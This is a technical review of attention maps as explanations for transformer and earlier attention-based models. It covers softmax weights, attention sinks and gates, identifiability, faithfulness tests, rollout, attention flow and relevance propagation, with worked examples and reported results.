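# Attention maps as explanations: where they work and where they fail in text, images, video and audio

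## What an attention map is and what it is asked to explain

An attention map is a heatmap of the attention weights that a neural network computes as it runs. Many networks for text, images, video and sound contain an attention mechanism, a component that uses these weights to set how much the network draws on each part of its input at each step. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within a step. When the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph are shaded by their weights, the result looks like an explanation, with the darkest words or brightest patches as the reasons for the output. Researchers have disputed that reading since at least 2019. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of failure modes in the transformer, the design behind most current models, reports that attention weights are still widely used for debugging while the debate over their causal validity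 continues.

A token is a part of the input that the network handles as a single position, such as a word, a piece of a word, a character, a square patch of an image, or a slice of audio.

### From scores to weights

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to translation because existing networks did badly on long sentences. Those networks compressed each source sentence, whatever its length, into a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed size. The new network kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation.

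*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the now-standard form of the computation. Every input token has a key vector, used for matching, and a value vector, which carries the content to pass on. The position the network is computing also has a query vector. The network scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

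In a simplified example, a network is translating *the black cat* into French and is about to produce *chat*. Its vectors hold two numbers each (in the 2017 model, each query and key had 64), and the query for this step is (2, 1).

| Input word | Key | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | (1, 0) |
| black | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | (0, 2) |
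| cat | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | (3, 1) |

The score is the dot product of the query and key, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For *cat*, this gives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 64.71. This exaggerates differences, so although the score of *cat* is twice that of *black*, its weight is more than seven times as large. The weighted sum of the values is then 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1) = (2.57, 1.07), and only this sum goes on to the rest of the network. A heatmap of the weights would show *cat* dark, *black* faint and *the* almost blank, but it would not show the value vectors.

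Written for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values packed into matrices Q, K and V, the computation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The division, which the example leaves out, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Bahdanau and colleagues had obtained their scores from a small neural network instead, and a single vector per word did duty as both key and value. The softmax and the weighted sum were the same. One side effect of softmax is that the weight has to go somewhere even when a step needs nothing from the input, and in many models it piles up on attention sinks, positions that draw heavy weight whatever their content.

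### Encoders, decoders, layers and heads

In a translation network of this kind, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder produces the translation from them one token at a time. Attention from the decoder to the encoder's vectors is called cross-attention, as in the example above. In self-attention, each word draws on the other words in the same sequence or, in a decoder, only on the ones before it. Most large language models consist of a decoder alone, so their attention maps show only self-attention.

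The 2017 model has six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Each attention computation runs eight times in parallel with different learned queries, keys and values, and each of these parallel computations is called a head. Translating one sentence therefore produces 144 separate sets of weights: 48 from the encoder, 48 from self-attention in the decoder and 48 from cross-attention. Current models produce far more. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that answers questions about images, has 1,152 heads in its language part, with 32 in each of 36 layers.

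Depth also changes what a position represents. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of *cat* contains some information from *the* and *black*, an effect known as context mixing. The 2014 encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues had the same problem, because it processed the sentence in both directions and every word's vector ended up with some information from the whole sentence.

### How researchers draw a map

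The 2014 translation network produced one set of attention weights per output word, so its map was easy to draw as a grid, with the translation down one side, the source along the other and a shade of grey in each cell showing the weight. A transformer produces a separate set of weights for each head in each layer, so whoever draws the map has to choose a layer and a head, or average over several.

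Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give a typical example from text. The model BERT classifies "This movie is great. I love it." as positive, using the vector of a special classification token. The map shows the attention weights from that token to every word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over that layer's heads. The map might look different for another layer. *Great* and *love* have some of the highest weights, so a reader will readily assume they are the reasons for the classification.

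An attention map for an image has to be enlarged to match the picture. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that writes captions for photographs. The network reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each caption word comes with 196 weights. To make a heatmap, the grid is enlarged 16 times in each direction and blurred with a Gaussian filter, which produces the soft outlines seen in such figures. The cells are also less local than they look, because each one summarises a region of the picture that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' regions. The method has hardly changed since. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on locating objects in images, folds the weights back into a grid, enlarges it by interpolation, normalises the values and lays the result over the image. If normalising stretches the weights over the full colour scale, a map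 of nearly even weights can look as vivid as one with a sharp peak.

Averaging over attention heads can hide the ones that matter, while selecting heads can give different results depending on the criterion. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines one map per head and layer, then averages over the heads of a layer to show the total relevance of each patch. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025), which examines how models recognise emotions in pictures, averages over all tokens as well as all heads, giving a single map of 1,600 patches for each cross-attention layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about one panel at a time, and measured how much weight each head placed on that panel. They selected 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, whose weight follows the panel being asked about.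 The low-scoring heads they show for contrast spread their weight in much the same way whatever the question. Only 13 of the selected heads also ranked in the top 100 under both of two older criteria for image-related heads.

The opposite extreme is to show a single hand-picked head. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026) shows its maps for Head 0 of a chosen block. The stated reasons are that, on preliminary inspection, this head had compact patterns, little background noise and a clear match to regions that people can interpret. This is fine for an illustration, but using the maps as evidence that the model works the way they suggest is circular, because the head was selected for looking like an explanation.

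### What people have wanted the maps to show

Bahdanau and colleagues printed four of their translation grids and wrote that these showed which source positions the network "considered more important" when it generated each word. A year later, *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (Cho, Courville and Bengio, 2015) surveyed systems for translation, image captioning, video description and speech recognition, all built on the same mechanism. The systems differed mainly in what each vector stood for: a word in its context, a region of a picture, a frame of video or a slice of sound. An utterance may have thousands of slices but only a dozen words, so the speech network also used its previous weights to compute the next ones.

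Each of the four applications came with an attention figure: a grid for translation, bright regions over photographs, small bars under video frames, and weights along a recording with marks at the true positions of the speech sounds. Cho and colleagues wrote that attention lets us "directly inspect the internal working" of the model, and that the size of a weight correlates highly with how predictive that part of the input is for the output. They reported no measurement of that correlation and supported the claim with the figures, whose alignments they said agree well with intuition. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues were more guarded. They mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and put sample maps in an appendix.

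These passages shift between claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most modest claim is that a map shows where the model looked. Taken literally, this means that the map gives the proportions in which one head blended its value vectors at one step, which is true by construction and needs no experiment. But those vectors are internal to the model, so on its own the claim tells us little about the corresponding words or pixels.

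A stronger claim is that the map shows correspondence, meaning that a given part of the input matches a given part of the output, as English *cat* matches French *chat*. A record of such matches is usually called an alignment, and people can mark one by hand and compare it with the map.

Another claim is that the part of the input the map marks caused the output, meaning that the output would have been different without it. Correspondence does not establish this. Suppose a network has just produced *New* and puts nearly all its weight on the source word *York* before producing *York*. The alignment is perfect, but *New* may have been enough to predict *York*, and the network might have produced the same word even if *York* had been missing from the source.

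Finally, someone may offer a map to help a person, such as a radiologist or a fact-checker, decide whether to accept the model's answer. That is a claim about the person's decisions, which the map could improve or worsen whether or not it correctly shows what caused the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach an actual goal, as a third property.

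Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It answers questions and displays a heatmap over the input text. The heatmap marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking maps and distrust the rest, so they do better at their task. The maps are plausible whenever the model is right, but they are wholly unfaithful because they have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

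An odd-looking map is no easier to judge. Lyu and colleagues point out that if a map for a film review highlights *the* and *a* but not *awesome*, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may really rely on *the* and *a* because of some accident in its training data. Inspecting the map more closely cannot show which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

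They also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic will always find inputs on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right approach to attention maps, which researchers have applied to tasks as different as translation and reading medical scans.

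### Saliency methods

Saliency methods, an alternative to attention maps, score each part of the input by its effect on the output, which is closer to what the causal claim needs. Some alter the input, for example by masking the word *great* in the film review and measuring how far the probability of "positive" falls. Others use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Gradients take little compute to calculate but can mislead. A network may respond so strongly to a word that a slight change makes almost no difference, and the gradient is then close to zero even though the word matters a great deal. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

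Saliency methods explain one particular output, such as why a classifier chose "malignant" and not "benign". Attention weights are not specific to any output class, so a classifier's attention map is the same whichever class one wants explained. Some methods combine the two approaches by weighting attention maps with gradients. Attention rollout uses attention alone, multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers to trace an output back to the input.

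### Ways of testing a map

Researchers can compare an attention map with a reference, such as word pairs that translators have marked or an outline drawn around an object. A match shows that the weights agree with what people consider relevant, but not that the model used those parts, unless one assumes that models reason as people do. The exception is an artificial task whose designer knows which inputs carry the answer, because a model that performs well must have relied on those inputs.

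Studies with people can test whether readers find a map convincing and make better decisions with it, but these studies give no information about the map's faithfulness, as the punctuation example shows.

Researchers can also change the attention weights and leave the input alone. If the output changes, it depends on those weights. Gandikota and Bau did this because, as they put it, tracking is only correlational. They made their 100 heads attend to a panel they chose, and the model's answer then described that panel in 83.1% of cases, against 16.7% expected by chance. The same intervention on other, randomly chosen heads did not redirect the answer.

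The opposite result, in which very different weights leave the output nearly the same, is harder to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, takes it to mean that the output does not determine a unique set of weights. Researchers dispute whether it also means that the original weights explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg trace that conclusion to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which they do not endorse. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because sorting programs can give identical results by entirely different procedures. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argue that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation.

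The most common check on the causal claim is the deletion test. The experimenter removes the parts that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls, then repeats this in random order or in another method's order. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster under its ranking. Sun describes two standard versions for text. Comprehensiveness removes the highlighted words, while sufficiency keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Images also have an insertion test, which starts from a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked patches first.

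Deleting the marked parts of an input can show that the model's output depends on them. The test can miss this dependence when the input is redundant. If a review contains both *great* and *love*, removing either one may change nothing. The larger worry is that a sentence with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the deleted word. Lyu and colleagues discuss one remedy from image research, which is to retrain the model on pictures with the same parts missing. Retrained classifiers kept a decent accuracy with 90% of the input removed, which suggests that strangeness accounts for part of the effect in ordinary deletion tests. However, retraining produces a different model from the one that needs explaining.

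In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They then removed image patches in steps of 5%, following the rankings of seven kinds of map, and scored each map by the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Attention from the last layer scored 0.407 and a random order 0.512, so the attention map carried information about what the model used. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that explains one class at a time, scored better still, at 0.336. Part of its lead came from being computed for a specific diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient maps over the three classes, the gradient methods scored between 0.403 and 0.475, no better as a group than plain attention. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, but a faithful map should reflect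 a poor model as accurately as a good one.

Those scores come from a version of the test that blocks the chosen patches inside the network's attention computation. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, the random order scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM 0.347, with overlapping margins of error. They suggest that Grad-CAM's clear lead nearly disappeared probably because black squares of that intensity are far from anything found in the scans.

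## What the mathematics lets an attention weight show

An attention map shows proportions, but it does not show how large each value vector is, which tokens went into it, or whether it pushed the answer up or down. In long inputs, quite different weights can produce the same output. These limits all follow from the transformer's equations, and researchers have measured how much they matter in real models.

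### The size of the value vector

A head adds up its value vectors in proportion to the weights, so even a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this measurable by writing a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

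Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the output matrix $W^O$ converts it into the form the rest of the network receives. Norm-weighted attention replaces the weight with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a comma whose vector $f(x)$ is (0.3, 0.4) and 0.3 on a noun whose vector is (3, 4). The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the norm-weighted values are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the comma and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the noun. A heatmap of the weights would show the comma as more than twice as important, although the noun contributes over four times as much to the output.

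Kobayashi and colleagues looked for such reversals in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input format adds a separator token, which has no content of its own, after each of the two paragraphs in a passage. Earlier researchers had found that many heads put large weights on this token, yet changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of hidden words. The vector lengths explain why. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 (where −1 means exactly opposite orders), so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors and the separator contributed little. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have no useful information to add.

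For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.06, so the lengths did not systematically cancel the weights. The lengths still varied within a head, with a standard deviation averaging 22% of the mean. A map is therefore most misleading where separators or punctuation dominate it. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors, while their weights hardly depend on how common they are. BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like *the* mostly through vector length, which an attention map omits.

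Norm-weighted attention measures the length of each vector but not its direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high values even though they cancel in the sum. It also covers only the output of the attention step, which later layers may amplify or leave unused.

### How much of a token is left at its position

Context mixing affects what the labels on a map mean. By the last layer, the vector at the position of *cat* is a blend of many words, but the map still prints *cat* beside it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated the composition of this blend in BERT with gradients. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of input token $x_i$ is

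$$c^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e^{\,l}_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

The numerator measures how much the vector changes when that token changes slightly, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. Across 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases, a token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth.

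The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7% is well above the less than 2% that each token would get from an even blend. In the last two layers, the original token was still the largest contributor at about 70% of positions. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear function to recover the input token from the final vector, and it picked the right token out of the sentence 93% of the time. A label on a late-layer map is therefore usually the right token, but most of the information in the vector at that position comes from other tokens. The same reasoning applies to patches in a vision transformer and slices of sound in a speech model.

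These shares are estimates because they come from gradients, and removing a token with a small share may still change the output a great deal.

### When different weights give the same output

Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, and a head gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. The middle token is the most important on the first map and the least important on the second. Everything after this head receives the same number in both cases, so it behaves the same way.

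Brunner and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the input is long enough. Let $n$ be the number of positions and $d_v$ the number of entries in a value vector. One row of weights, $a$, produces the output $aT$, where $T$ is a matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$. A changed row $a+\delta$ gives the same output and still consists of valid weights if it meets these conditions:

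$$\delta T=0,\qquad \sum_j\delta_j=0,\qquad a_j+\delta_j\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

All the rows of $T$ were computed from value vectors with $d_v$ entries, so $\delta T=0$ amounts to at most $d_v$ independent equations. Requiring the changes to sum to zero adds one more. With $n$ unknowns, the weights can therefore change in at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions without affecting the output. The last condition limits how far they can move. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every weight can fall slightly, and any of these directions works if the step is short enough. The three-token example has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 such direction.

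In BERT, a value vector has 64 entries. A sentence of 30 one-token words gives 30 unknown weights and up to 65 equations, one for each entry and one because the weights sum to 1. If the words' value vectors are linearly independent, only one set of weights gives the observed output. The speech recogniser Whisper also uses 64-entry value vectors, but it turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 positions. The weights for a single step could therefore change in at least 1,500 − 65 = 1,435 directions without affecting the output.

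We cannot tell from the number of directions how different the alternative maps can be. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the other weights are close to zero and can hardly fall, so the alternative maps may have to stay close to the original. They can differ from it much more when the weights are spread evenly.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no influence. They split the attention matrix $A$ into a part that $T$ maps to zero and a remainder, and called the remainder effective attention:

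$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(A),\qquad A^{\perp}T=AT$$

$\mathrm{LN}(T)$, the left null space of $T$, is the set of row vectors that $T$ maps to zero. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and became less alike as length increased. Effective attention also lacked the heavy weight on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

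Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof shows other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could have produced them, because it leaves out the step that computes the weights. Weights come from the scores $QK^T$. If the keys have $d_k$ entries, the score matrix has a rank of at most $d_k$, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most $d_k$ of them. Taking logarithms of an alternative set of weights recovers the scores it would need, up to a constant for each row. If the rank of that score matrix exceeds $d_k$ whatever constants are chosen, no queries and keys with $d_k$ entries can produce those weights.

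To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. All of them needed scores of rank above 64, the head's limit. The experiment shows that the head usually cannot produce arbitrary alternatives, but 1,000 random draws could easily miss the few that it could. The researchers still conclude that the weights can be non-unique, and they propose changing the architecture to fix this, for instance by using shorter keys. In a one-layer sentiment classifier, shortening the keys from 64 entries to one also raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.4%.

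The objection is also weaker for some maps than for others. In cross-attention, the score matrix has one row per output token. A 20-word transcript therefore has a score matrix of rank 20 at most, however many audio positions there are, so a rank limit of 64 does not rule out any possible score matrix. More importantly, whether the head could have produced another map matters only for the claim that the model might have worked differently. Even if it could not, the component that effective attention removes has no influence on the output, and in a long input that component may account for some of the pattern on a map.

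### Weights without a sign

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight can't show whether a word counts for or against an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a restaurant review that contains both *good service* and *horrible garbage*. The model classifies the review as negative. An attention map can mark both phrases as important, but it can't show that *good service* counts against that classification.

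Their faithfulness violation test checks the direction of the effect. It takes the input part $x^*$ with the largest score under some explanation $w$, removes it, and measures the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so an attention map fails whenever removing its top-ranked part makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a part (cutting it out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank) to reduce the effect of strange inputs.

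| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | VQA 2.0 questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The table gives the share of examples with a violation. For questions about images, the region with the most attention counted against the model's answer in four out of ten cases. Multiplying each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the answer's score changes with that weight) nearly eliminated these violations.

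Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the missing sign, but this seems to be only part of the reason. In their results, multiplying by the size of the gradient, which has no sign either, helped about as much as using the sign alone and considerably more on AG News, probably because it moves a more influential part to the top of the ranking. The test checks only the top-ranked part and counts any rise in confidence, however slight, so a rate of 0.40 does not mean that 40% of the map is wrong. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, lower-ranked parts often had the expected effect.

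### Attention sinks and gates

BERT's separator token is an attention sink. In models that generate text, positions cannot attend to later ones, and the sink is often the first token, the only one that every position can attend to.

Softmax encourages sinks because a head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot give every position a weight near zero. Suppose nine words all have a score of 0 and none of them is useful to the head. Without a sink, each word gets a weight of 1/9, and the head passes on the average of their value vectors. Now add a tenth token with a score of 5 and a value vector close to zero. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, this token's weight is 148.4 / 157.4, or about 0.94. The nine words share the remaining 0.06, so the head's output shrinks to about 6% of what it was. On a heatmap, the sink looks like the most important token in the input, even though it adds almost nothing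 to the output.

If this account is right, a head with another way to reduce its output should not need a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) provides strong evidence for it by adding a gate after the attention computation. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes it, the gate for head $h$ is

$$g_h(x)=\sigma(xW^g_h),\qquad \text{gated output}=g_h(x)\odot \text{head}_h$$

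where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near 0 switches the head off for that token. The softmax stays the same, and its weights still sum to 1.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that such gates eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% when every head had its own gate. It fell only to 30.1% when all heads used the same gate value, which makes sense if different heads need to switch off at different times. The gated model also did better on inputs longer than its training inputs, scoring 58.8 against 31.7 on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens. *ZetaGPT* (2026), a reference implementation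 of a language model, now uses the design.

Gates keep attention weights from piling up on an empty token, which makes the rest of the map easier to read. But a position's contribution then depends on the gate as well as on the weight and the value vector. A head can have a sharp, sensible-looking map at a step where its gate is almost closed, and the map doesn't show that. Gates also don't fix context mixing or the weights' lack of a sign. Vision transformers have sinks too, usually on patches with little content.

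### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout was designed to deal with context mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the network as a set of paths that lead from the output back to the input tokens. They first average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer to get $W_l$. They then allow for the residual connection, which adds each position's previous vector to the result of the attention step:

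$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for what a position keeps from itself. Rollout then multiplies the matrices from the first layer up:

$$\tilde A_1=A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Suppose a network has two layers and two tokens. In the second layer, position 1 puts a weight of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on position 2. Accounting for the residual connection changes these weights to 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose also that, after the same adjustment in the first layer, position 1 consists of 0.6 of token 1 and 0.4 of token 2, while position 2 consists of 0.3 of token 1 and 0.7 of token 2. Token 2's share of the final vector at position 1 is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415. The last layer's map shows a weight of only 0.1 on position 2, because most of token 2's share had already entered position 1 in the first layer.

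The multiplication is correct only if each layer blends vectors in these proportions. Rollout therefore assumes that all value vectors count equally, all heads are equally important, attention and the residual connection contribute half each, and the other layers between attention steps change nothing. Like a plain attention map, a rollout map is the same for every possible answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's vectors change.

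Attention flow starts from the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that token and the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 2 has a path through position 1 with a capacity of 0.4 and another through position 2 with a capacity of 0.05, so its flow is 0.45. Token 1 has a flow of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. The two values add up to more than 1 because flow is computed separately for each token. Flow therefore measures how much could have passed through, and it relies on the same assumptions about heads and value vectors as rollout.

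Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker, recorded the change in the model's prediction, and checked how well each map matched these effects. The final layer's attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the first layer's attention reached 0.69, so on this task choosing the right layer worked nearly as well as combining all six. On a sentiment model, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

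Flow also takes more computing time, which Abnar and Zuidema say grows with the fourth power of the input length, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) says flow needs too much computation to evaluate on large language models. That paper also tried rollout on a model that generates text and found large artefacts on the last two image patches, possibly because each position could attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that such models would bias both methods, though they expected the bias to favour the first tokens. They advised correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

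### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticise rollout for highlighting irrelevant tokens and for adding up contributions that should have cancelled out. Their method keeps the multiplication across layers but changes what goes into each matrix. For a chosen class with score $y_t$, such as "dog" in an image classifier, they compute

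$$\bar A_l=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^+\right],\qquad C=\bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

The gradient $\nabla A_l=\partial y_t/\partial A_l$ measures how a small change in each attention weight would affect the score for that class. $R_l$ contains a relevance score for each weight, calculated by dividing up the class score backwards through the network. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. For a classifier, the explanation is the row of $C$ for the classification token.

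In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), the same three researchers replaced the relevance score with the attention weight itself. The map $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each self-attention layer updates it:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\right],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

Multiplying a weight of 0.6 by its gradient of −0.5 gives −0.3, which is set to 0, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 1.5 gives 0.3. Only the position with the smaller weight remains on the map. Further rules cover cross-attention, so the method also works for encoder-decoder models and models that combine images with text.

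Both versions produce a different map for each class, and heads that do not affect the class contribute nothing to the average. Both assume that the effect of a small change in a weight indicates how much the whole weight matters. This assumption can fail when the model already responds as strongly as it can. They also assume that positive contributions can be multiplied from layer to layer, as in rollout. Setting negative products to zero keeps many tokens that suppress the answer from appearing as reasons for it, but it also prevents the map from showing evidence against the answer.

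### Dividing the answer among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score for one answer and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working from the last layer to the first. If one input contributes 6 to a unit's value of 10 and another contributes 4, they receive 60% and 40% of that unit's relevance. The total relevance is meant to stay the same at every layer, and relevance can be negative.

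Attention is difficult for this method because it multiplies two computed quantities, the weights $A$ and the values $V$, to obtain the output $O$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half the relevance to each:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores. For a row of scores $z_i$ and weights $s_i$, the rule is

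$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

From there it goes to the queries and keys. AttnLRP therefore covers both what a head passed on and why it attended where it did, while an attention map shows only where it attended.

The rules are approximate. The softmax rule replaces the function with a straight-line approximation around the actual scores. Softmax gives equal weights even when all scores are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to a constant term rather than to any token. The rule for normalisation layers, which rescale vectors, passes relevance through unchanged. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) add in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore information about each token's position, which also stops the total relevance from staying constant.

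Splitting relevance equally between weights and values also makes the explanation depend partly on how a programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4. If a network computes 2 × 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The product is 24 either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove all of it.

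You et al. then compared several methods on BERT sentiment classifiers for single sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). One of them, CP-LRP, is an older variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. The first measure in the table is the correlation with leave-one-out scores, which are the changes in the output when each token is blocked in turn. The second is a deletion test that compares removing the lowest-ranked tokens first with removing the highest-ranked first. Higher values are better for both.

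| Method | Leave-one-out, SST | Leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both LRP variants did far better than rollout, which suggests that the parts of the network that rollout leaves out matter a great deal. CP-LRP matched or beat AttnLRP on every measure except deletion on SST, even though it ignores how the model arrived at its attention weights. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, whose linear approximation breaks down when removing a token changes the scores substantially.

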